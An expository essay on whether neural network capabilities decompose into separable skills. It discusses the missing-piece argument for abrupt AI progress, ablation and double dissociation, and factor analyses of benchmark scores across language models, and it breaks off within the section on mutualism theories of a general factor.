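# Whether neural network capabilities decompose into separable skills

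## What it would mean for a model to have separate skills

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The largest ones, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can translate, write software, prove theorems and answer questions about tax law. A model's *capability* is what it can do on a class of tasks, judged by its performance. A *skill* is a proposed component of capability that several tasks draw on, such as doing arithmetic or keeping track of a long document. People who forecast AI progress often treat a model as a list of skills, each present or missing. Developers choose the training data and the network's overall layout, but they don't build in the individual skills. Training determines how the network does each task, so only experiments can show whether it has components that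 match the list.

### The missing-piece argument

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument that AI progress could be abrupt. Suppose an accountant's job requires reading invoices, knowing the tax rules, doing sums and remembering what each client asked for last month. A model that does the first three superbly and cannot do the fourth still needs a person beside it. Give it the fourth and it can do the job alone, although only one entry on the list has changed. The argument has four premises:

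1. Some valuable kind of work draws on several skills.
2. The skills are complements, so that great strength in one does little to make up for the lack of another.
3. A model can be good at all of them except one.
4. Developers can then supply the last one fairly quickly, without spoiling the others.

If all four conditions hold, a model stays of little use while it acquires most of the skills on the list and becomes much more useful when it acquires the last one, as in any process where the worst input limits the output.

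Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how a better image generator improved AI-made slide decks. Language models could already read documents and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the deck by writing code, and the results were dull. The decks improved at once when Google released an image generator that could draw a whole slide, including the words, as a single picture. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel predicted on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that there would be "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solve continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, though he expected labs to release broken early versions first. In a later essay, quoted on the same site, he estimated that human-level continual learning was another five to ten years away, and he no longer expected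 runaway gains for whoever made progress first. If a skill develops gradually over that long, it is hard to say whether a model has it or lacks it along the way.

The complementarity premise has drawn the most direct criticism. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews a version of the argument in which a machine must reach a minimum level in every ability before it can replace a person. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough overall, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when they replaced human drivers. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's stronger abilities before it replaces them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no jump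 in navigation. The reply fails for some abilities, because a human driver can't gain a computer's speed by using one.

A model's strengths can also compensate for its gaps. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided general intelligence into ten equally weighted domains taken from the psychology of human ability. They described how developers use a model's capacity to take in very long texts as a substitute for the long-term memory it lacks. They consider such workarounds inefficient and brittle. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, so a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that ten equal weights still make intelligence a flat checklist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) nevertheless uses a similar list, describing each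 system by a profile over ten cognitive faculties.

Some related arguments about sudden gains in ability do not depend on separate skills. In an exchange between two AI safety researchers (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of its successor's ability. His example was the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. The missing piece in this argument is a design idea, and adding it might raise every skill together. A wiki page, *Missing gear for intelligence*, distinguishes this "secret sauce" (a large conceptual breakthrough) from a "missing gear" (a small final part) and from a "payoff threshold", which requires only that one rising quantity crosses a line. AI Impacts illustrates the threshold with boats, where steady improvement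 can still end in a sudden change once a boat can reach the next island.

The argument from a list of skills works only if a model can lack one skill while being strong at the rest. If skills always rise and fall together, a model that is poor at one is poor at the others too, so there is never a single missing skill left to add.

The clearest cases of a model lacking a single skill are those where the system lacks a component. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, zero out of ten for hearing because it could not process sound. Both GPT-4 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, got zero for long-term memory storage, even though the mathematics score rose from four to ten out of ten between them. A model that stops learning when its training ends has nowhere to store new memories. Mollick's slides improved because Google joined a better image generator to a language model. These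 cases show that an AI product can lack a component, but it is much less clear that skills trained into the same network, such as translation and arithmetic, can go missing one at a time.

### What a network is made of

A neural network takes in numbers, passes them through a series of layers and outputs numbers. In a language model, the input represents text and the output represents guesses about what comes next. The layers contain *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a single output number. The weights are *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, and large models have many billions of them. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures its error, slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most language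 models are *transformers*, which also contain *attention heads*. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, so the network's activity at the word "she" can reflect a name from three sentences earlier.

Researchers measure a model's skills from outside with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To study skills inside the network, they use *ablation*, which means switching off or replacing part of the network's activity, perhaps one attention head or a few hundred neurons, and running the benchmark again to see how far the score drops.

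### Three senses of separability

Two skills are *separable* if one can change while the other stays nearly the same. The change may be a difference between models, a loss through damage, or a gain through training. People who disagree about whether AI has separate skills are sometimes talking about different kinds of change.

Skills are separable *across models* if, in a large collection of models, the score on one skill barely helps predict the score on the other. Showing this requires benchmark results from many models, not just one uneven model. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures unevenness in human standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores spread around their average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of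 visual puzzles. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average. Relative to people, both models were better at the mathematics than at the puzzles, but both scores rose from one model to the next. Every model in a collection could be this uneven even if the two scores were perfectly correlated.

Two skills are separable *within a model* if they depend on different parts of it. The natural test is to ablate one part and check whether the model loses one skill but keeps the other.

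Two skills are separable *in learning* if a model can acquire one without getting better or worse at the other. The evidence comes from testing the same network repeatedly during training. AI companies spend money as if skills were roughly separable in this way. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This spending does not prove that the skills are separable, since practice with Excel might improve many other skills too.

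Skills can be separable in one of these senses but not in others, as an invented example shows. A laboratory trains a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of French text and arithmetic problems. The models score 30, 55 and 80 out of 100 in French, and 25, 50 and 75 in arithmetic. The two scores rise together from one model to the next, and tests during training show them rising together there too. In the large model, switching off one group of neurons cuts arithmetic from 75 to 10 but French only from 80 to 78. Switching off another group cuts French from 80 to 15 but arithmetic only from 75 to 73. The skills are therefore separable within the large model, but not across models or during training.

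A second laboratory keeps model size fixed and independently varies the amounts of French and arithmetic in the training data. Its models come out strong in both, weak in both, or strong in only one, so the skills are now separable across models. Yet within a model that is good at both, the same neurons may be used for both skills, so that any ablation that hurts French also hurts arithmetic.

The missing-piece argument requires only one model that lacks a single skill and a way to add that skill while leaving the others intact. Such a model can exist even if the skills correlate strongly in most models. The second requirement is separability in learning. The argument does not strictly require each skill to have its own neurons, but separate neurons would make its premises easier to believe, because a developer could then add to one part of the network and leave the rest alone.

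### Double dissociation

The standard evidence for separate parts comes from the study of brain injury. In *double dissociation*, damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955 for patients with injuries in different places. The first laboratory's large model gives a textbook case:

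| | Arithmetic points lost | French points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to group P | 65 | 2 |
| Damage to group Q | 2 | 65 |

The top row alone would be weak evidence, because arithmetic may just be more fragile than French, so that damage of that size anywhere in the network would wreck it first. Davies cites an old example from Karl Lashley's work on rats, in which destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any region, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while its ability to run a simpler one survived the loss of half. The bottom row answers this objection, because there French collapses and arithmetic survives.

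Teuber thought conclusive proof required a double dissociation. Later writers have been more careful, and Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) explains why, using allergies as an example. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another prawns but not peanuts, even though the systems that digest the two foods overlap almost entirely and differ only in some small late step. By the same reasoning, French and arithmetic could share nearly all their neurons and still produce the same table, as long as each also had a small group of its own that it couldn't do without.

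Chater also worries that backups can produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the right hand and the legs. A person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write on the blackboard, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. This pattern comes entirely from which tasks the person can do another way. Likewise, if a network has spare routes for some skills, a score that survives ablation may reflect a backup, and the network may have used the damaged part before the ablation. Davies thinks double dissociation can still support the existence of separate parts, in the ordinary way that evidence supports a theory that explains it well, but that theory has to compete with other explanations.

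### Nearly decomposable systems

A network is *modular* if its different functions depend on largely distinct parts. Skills are *entangled* if they share parameters or internal activity, so that changing one changes another. Real networks could easily lie between these extremes. Even in the invented table, the small entries are 2, not 0. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, usefully describes this middle ground.

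Simon imagines a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which start at very different temperatures. After a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly even throughout the building. The heat flows can be described by a matrix in which r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and all numbers outside the blocks are below some small bound ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is then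 enough.

A similar grid works for skills, with a row for each part of the network that a researcher damages, a column for each skill, and the resulting loss of performance in each cell. The losses off the diagonal are zero in a perfectly modular network and about as large as those on the diagonal in a thoroughly entangled one. In a nearly decomposable network they are small but not zero, and how many networks qualify depends on the choice of ε, as Simon noted of systems in general. He also allowed for exceptions. An economy, for example, is nearly decomposable by industry except for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most of the rest. A language model might similarly have a shared ability, such as parsing sentences, that almost every other skill depends on.

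Another of Simon's examples shows why the degree of coupling matters to the missing-piece argument. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred, because a burglar can set each dial and leave it alone. The door still opens only when the tenth dial is right. If turning the tenth dial moved the other nine a little, the burglar would have to readjust them, but the method would still work. If it moved them a lot, having set the first nine correctly would help very little.

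The comparison with the building is weaker for systems with non-linear causes, whose effects do not simply add up. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on the 1962 paper, points out that the paper leaves these causes out and that they make it harder to disentangle the influence of connected subsystems. Neural networks are non-linear by design. Two ablations that each do little harm can do severe damage together, for instance when each part is the other's backup, so a grid built from one ablation at a time can make a network look more decomposable than it is.

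## Factor analysis: how many dimensions explain scores across models

*Factor analysis* is the usual way to test whether skills are separable across models. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a *general factor*, a statistical dimension that correlates positively with every test score. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly than people do. Researchers disagree about how many further dimensions there are, partly because they count them differently.

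### From scores to factors

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the analyst first *standardises* each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation. This gives every column an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then computes the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

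Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations with a few quantities that nobody has measured directly. With one factor, the equation is

z_j = λ_j f + ε_j

Here z_j is a model's standardised score on benchmark j, and f is the model's position on the factor. The *loading* λ_j, which is fixed for each benchmark, measures how strongly the benchmark is linked to the factor. The term ε_j covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, including luck and quirks of format. The equation implies that benchmarks j and k correlate at λ_j × λ_k, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If one set of loadings reproduces every correlation in the table, one factor is enough. If two coding tests correlate at 0.9 where their loadings predict 0.72, they have something in common beyond the general factor, and the analyst may add a second factor.

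With several factors the equation becomes z = Λf + ε, where Λ is a grid of loadings with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. The correlations it implies are

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations between the factors and Ψ holds the variance peculiar to each benchmark. Ψ has entries only on its diagonal, so the factors must account for every correlation between two different benchmarks.

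Many studies of AI models use a related method, *principal component analysis*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This method has no error term ε. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it in effect assumes no benchmark has errors of its own, so the quirks of individual benchmarks get mixed into the components.

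Suppose that twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.79. Each standardised test contributes 1 unit of variance, for a total of 12. In principal component analysis, the first component weights all the tests equally. Its *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it carries, is 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or about 81% of the total. The other eleven components have eigenvalues of 0.21 each. Factor analysis of the same correlations gives one factor, with a loading of √0.79, or about 0.89, on every test. That factor accounts for 79% of the total variance and 100% of the *common variance*, the part that the tests share. All three percentages describe the same data, so a figure for "variance explained" can't be interpreted without knowing which kind it is.

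The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at only 0.5, the first component explains (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of the variance with five tests and 54% with twelve.

### Deciding how many to keep

In real data each extra factor improves the fit a little, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it explains more variance than a single test. *Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

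Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can both discard a real skill. If six coding tests and six writing tests correlate at 0.85 within each kind and 0.75 between kinds, the eigenvalues are 9.75, 0.75, and ten of 0.15. The second component is exactly the difference between coding and writing, and its eigenvalue is five times as large as each of the later ones. Kaiser's rule discards it, and so would parallel analysis with about a hundred models.

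If the analyst keeps both factors anyway, they can be described either as a general factor with 94% of the common variance plus a small contrast between coding and writing, or as equally important coding and writing skills that correlate at 0.88. Both descriptions fit the data equally well because the analyst can *rotate* the factors, which means choosing new axes for the same space. Part of the argument over whether models have one ability or several is therefore about the choice of axes. The data can still show how strongly the skills correlate, and here the correlation is very strong whichever axes the analyst prefers.

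### One dominant dimension

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests all the models itself under the same conditions. The snapshot, from 6 July 2026, listed 548 configurations, each one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks with enough scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' answers to professional tasks head to head, Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and two tests from the τ-Bench family involve serving simulated customers. The other eight cover areas such as graduate-level science, physics research problems, coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

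Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% in the invented example. Parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with a threshold from random data, kept only one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, also kept one.

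That verdict is less decisive than it looks because the eigenvalues must add up to twelve, and the first left only 2.47 for the other eleven. A second factor would have needed 1.57, nearly two thirds of that remainder, to pass. The second eigenvalue was about four times the average of those eleven, which is the kind of result the coding and writing example would produce.

Zhu also clustered models by their factor scores, using a larger set of 409 configurations and the nine benchmarks for which nearly all of them had scores. Two groups fit best under all three clustering methods, one stronger and one weaker. If the leaderboard contained distinct types of specialist, the groups might instead have differed in what they were good at. The typical model in the stronger group came out in March 2026, and the typical model in the weaker group in September 2025.

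### Removing release date and model size

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged six to sixteen because both grow with age, but the correlation mostly disappears among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, a small gap for skills as different as coding and mathematics. But Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates pushes correlations up. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

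To allow for this, Zhu used a straight line to predict each benchmark's scores from the models' release dates, then repeated the factor analysis on the prediction errors. If the general factor reflected only the passage of time, it would collapse. Zhu extracted three factors and tracked the first one's share of the common variance, because with only one factor the share would always be 100%. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval was wide, from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. The drop was 24.1 points when each base model was counted once, rather than once for each of its settings. Parallel analysis of the date-adjusted scores still kept one factor.

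Much of the general factor seems to be shared progress over time, but much of it remains after that progress is removed. The adjustment is also rather strict, because it removes newer models' real gains in capability along with everything else that changed between releases.

Kearns similarly adjusted for model size, using scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between groups was 0.64. Two groups that both involved looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a sports group and a logic group correlated at only 0.11. For each group, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve predicting the score from the number of parameters, then correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not predict. The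 average correlation dropped to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis supported keeping five factors before the adjustment and six after it. Removing the effect of size therefore weakened the general dimension by roughly a fifth or a quarter, depending on the measure.

Kearns nevertheless concludes, from a comparison of factor models, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. An ordinary model found a dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. A model that took size into account and replaced the raw scores with a logistic transformation of them found three substantial factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns also ran a model with the transformation but without size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation split the general factor, not the removal of size. Zhu at first attributed the split to removing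 size and based the 15-point threshold on that reading, then corrected the account of Kearns but left the threshold unchanged.

A change of scale can have this effect because benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. If models that differ in only one ability take an easy test and a hard one, the weak models may all score near zero on the hard test and the strong models near 100% on the easy one. The easy test then distinguishes only among the weak models, and the hard test only among the strong ones. Scores on the two tests therefore correlate imperfectly, and a method that assumes linear relationships may add a second factor even though there is only one ability. A logistic transformation corrects for this by stretching the scale near both ends.

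The correction can raise or lower the largest factor's share. It cut the share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, whereas a similar transformation raised it from 74.5% to 91.8% in Zhu's. The shares are not strictly comparable, since Zhu calculated them before rotation and Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. Scores on Kearns's three main factors start to rise at successively larger model sizes. The first factor covers counting and simple formulas, and the third covers puzzles with many steps. The factors could be three skills, or they could partly reflect three levels of difficulty.

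### Signs of a second dimension

Zhu tested whether the four work benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss. Only one factor met the rule fixed in advance, so by that rule they do not. Zhu then extracted three factors anyway from the date-adjusted scores. All four work benchmarks loaded on the first factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01 (a loading can exceed 1 when factors correlate). A test of broad factual knowledge also loaded on it at 0.69, more strongly than two of the work benchmarks did, so the factor may not be specific to work. A graduate-level science test and an instruction-following test had the highest loadings on the second factor, and a set of physics research problems dominated the third. The third factor correlated at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second. The loadings were also imprecise. The interval for one of the τ-Bench tests ran from 0.10 to 0.78.

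Zhu also looked for extra dimensions by trying to predict each work benchmark's scores from the other eleven. Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the factors and the prediction rule on four of them, and checked the predictions on the fifth. The simpler predictor used each model's average score on the other benchmarks, while the richer one used three factor scores.

With *ridge regression*, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, the average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores and the three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), in units where each benchmark has a variance of 1. A second linear method gave almost the same result, and the gain was slightly larger with four or five factors. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the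 average, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better overall, and tree methods tend to perform poorly with only 96 examples. However, the plan had not specified which method would decide the result, so the reversal counts against the finding.

The average also gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight, while the regression can weight the three factor scores unequally. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better weights on one dimension rather than from extra dimensions. The first factor alone might have settled this, but it explained only 11% of the variance, and Zhu notes that the data determine its direction poorly. The gain was no larger for the work benchmarks than for the other eight, where it averaged 0.048, so any extra structure doesn't amount to a distinct skill at paid work.

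A more recognisable second dimension appears in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis written after Google released Gemini 3. The first principal component carried about half the variance in Epoch AI's data, with fairly even positive weights on the benchmarks. The second was on the borderline of significance in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of using a computer and doing office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics:

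| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | visual prediction | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This is some evidence, though not strong, that skill at agentic work and skill at mathematics can vary separately, and that a developer's priorities affect the balance between them. Few models had scores on every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the models with the most similar scores, which may make models look more alike than they are. The component may also reflect a rivalry between two companies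 at one moment as much as a lasting division between skills. The correlations alone can't show whether the large first component reflects one underlying ability or developers' efforts to improve everything at once.

### Why the counts differ

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling (raw skill at predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with about as many models as tasks. Still, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A general factor can't produce opposite effects like these, so at least one kind of training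 seems to have affected the two abilities differently.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. Scores on their twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical mental tests in people. Parallel analysis suggested a single dimension, but a one-factor model did not fit well. They settled on a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50%. They caution that the general factor may be inflated because their tests were all verbal or mathematical, with none of spatial ability.

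Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, reported eight skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning, from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Neither criterion accounts for chance. With 60 rows and 44 columns of unrelated random numbers, the largest eigenvalue would be around 3, and many others would exceed 1, the cutoff in Kaiser's rule. The method also forced the skills to be uncorrelated, which tends to divide a general factor among them.

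The number of dimensions depends as much on the choice of tests as on the rule for counting them. At one extreme, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that the first component explained 95.25% of the variance for ten models on 23 tasks, all about cybersecurity. Broader collections are more likely to show a second dimension. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing, and found that two dimensions best predicted held-out scores. Even there, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, although parallel analysis allowed up to three factors.

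Scores on an unusual test may be almost unrelated to the general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. They then gave a handful of models a version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test used to measure reasoning in people. When the patterns were images, scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on the standard benchmarks. That figure could easily be far off because so few models were tested, but it suggests that the strength of the general factor depends partly on which tests developers and leaderboards favour.

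| Work | Models | Tests | Rule | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method (balances fit against simplicity) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1, with a second added for fit |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 |
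| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | best prediction of hidden scores | 2 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 |

Parallel analysis has found both one dimension and five, so the choice of rule for counting dimensions can't fully explain why the results differ. The number of models also matters, because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows. A dimension that explains much less of the variation in scores could therefore pass the test in Kearns's collection of more than four thousand models than in Zhu's 96.

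Weak components are easy to overinterpret when the sample is small. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 19 models and five benchmarks, and its second component, which explains 7% of the variance, separates elementary mathematics and coding from harder mathematics and science. The paper labels these groups "execution" and "reasoning", but "easy" and "hard" would fit about as well.

I would not put much weight on any particular count.

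### Uneven models and missing skills

The missing-piece argument requires only one uneven model, and a general factor doesn't rule that out. In the invented example with twelve tests, 21% of the variance on each test is independent of the factor, so a model of exactly average general ability would score more than 0.9 standard deviations from the average on about one test in twenty. Real models show gaps of this size. When Zhu predicted GDPval scores from the other benchmarks, one version of Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored well below their predictions. Very uneven models may also be rarer on leaderboards than in laboratories because, as Kearns points out, companies might release only the models that do well in internal tests.

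A skill that every model lacks is a more serious problem for factor analysis. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance and their correlations with other tests are undefined, so the analyst has to drop the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, so a factor analysis of those scores would have had to leave that ability out. Factor analysis could therefore find a single general ability across the remaining tests even if every model lacked the same essential skill.

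Standardising hides milder versions of the same problem. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on one test and 3, 2 and 1 on another. After standardising, both sets of scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The tests correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variance, although all three models do well on the first test and very badly on the second. In Zhu's data, for example, most scores on the physics research problems are close to zero, but after standardising they have the same mean and variance as the scores on every other test.

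A skill that all models lack can't show up in the analysis until some model acquires it. It may then appear as its own dimension while some models have it and others don't, but that dimension disappears if every developer adds the skill to the same standard.

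## What could produce a general factor

A dominant general factor is a pattern in a table of scores, and several different causes could produce it. People's test scores show a weaker form of the same pattern, and psychologists have argued about its cause for a century. The cause matters to the missing-piece argument because only some of the possible causes would allow a model to lack just one skill.

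### One ability or many small elements

Spearman thought that mental tests correlate because they all draw on one underlying quantity, which he called mental energy. Later psychologists proposed mental speed, working memory or brain size instead. The equivalent for language models would be one general ability that grows with more parameters and more data. If this ability alone determined performance, a developer could not improve a model at one skill without improving it at all the others, and a list of skills would describe only the tests.

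The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson disagreed. In 1916 he used dice to show that a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) traces how Thomson developed the idea over the next 35 years. In the mature version, the mind contains a large number of small elements, or "bonds". A bond could be a gene, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each test draws on some of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those bonds.

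Let every bond vary independently from person to person, with a variance of 1, and let test j use each bond with probability p_j.

- Test j uses about p_j N bonds, so its scores have a variance of about p_j N.
- Tests j and k have about p_j p_k N bonds in common. The other bonds are independent and add nothing to the covariance, so the covariance is also about p_j p_k N.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

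r_jk = p_j p_k N / √(p_j N × p_k N) = √(p_j p_k)

If every test uses the same fraction p of the bonds, any two tests correlate at about p. With 1,000 bonds and p = 0.5, each test uses about 500 bonds and shares about 250 with any other test, so the correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Human mental tests correlate at roughly this level. The average correlation in Zhu's leaderboard data is 0.79, which would require each benchmark to use about 79% of the bonds.

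The result has the same form as the one-factor equation, in which tests j and k correlate at λ_j × λ_k, with √p_j as the loading λ_j. Factor analysis would therefore find a general factor that fits almost perfectly, even though a person's level on one bond does not predict their level on any other. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of research notes, concludes that correlations alone cannot separate the two accounts. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both to test scores and also finds them statistically indistinguishable.

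Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he wanted to avoid, because bonds that can each contribute to any test are general ability cut into pieces. This is partly fair, but the bonds are still separable, since they vary independently and a developer could in principle improve one without the others. A missing bond would be hard to notice, though. A model without one bond out of a thousand would do very slightly worse on every test that used it and would not fail any of them.

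Psychologists have had other doubts about Thomson's sampling theory. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings, even though a narrow test should need few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks seem to share most of their elements. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to randomly shared elements should impair everything a little. In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, Willerman and Bailey (1987) similarly thought the theory was probably wrong because at least some verbal and nonverbal abilities are independent. Researchers can test for the same selective damage in a neural network by ablating parts of it.

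### Skills that help each other grow

Clear water, plentiful fish and varied plants might go together in a group of lakes without any hidden quantity of "lake quality" behind them, because each helps the others. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), use this comparison to introduce *mutualism*, the theory that mental abilities correlate because they support each other's growth. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

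dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, a_i sets how fast it grows, K_i is the level it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, so the final level is the level the ability would reach alone plus the help from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each ability's growth limit, K, independently and set every M, the strength of one ability's effect on another's growth, to 0.05. The final ability levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. A second simulation, without these effects but with limits that correlated at 0.5, gave nearly the same results.

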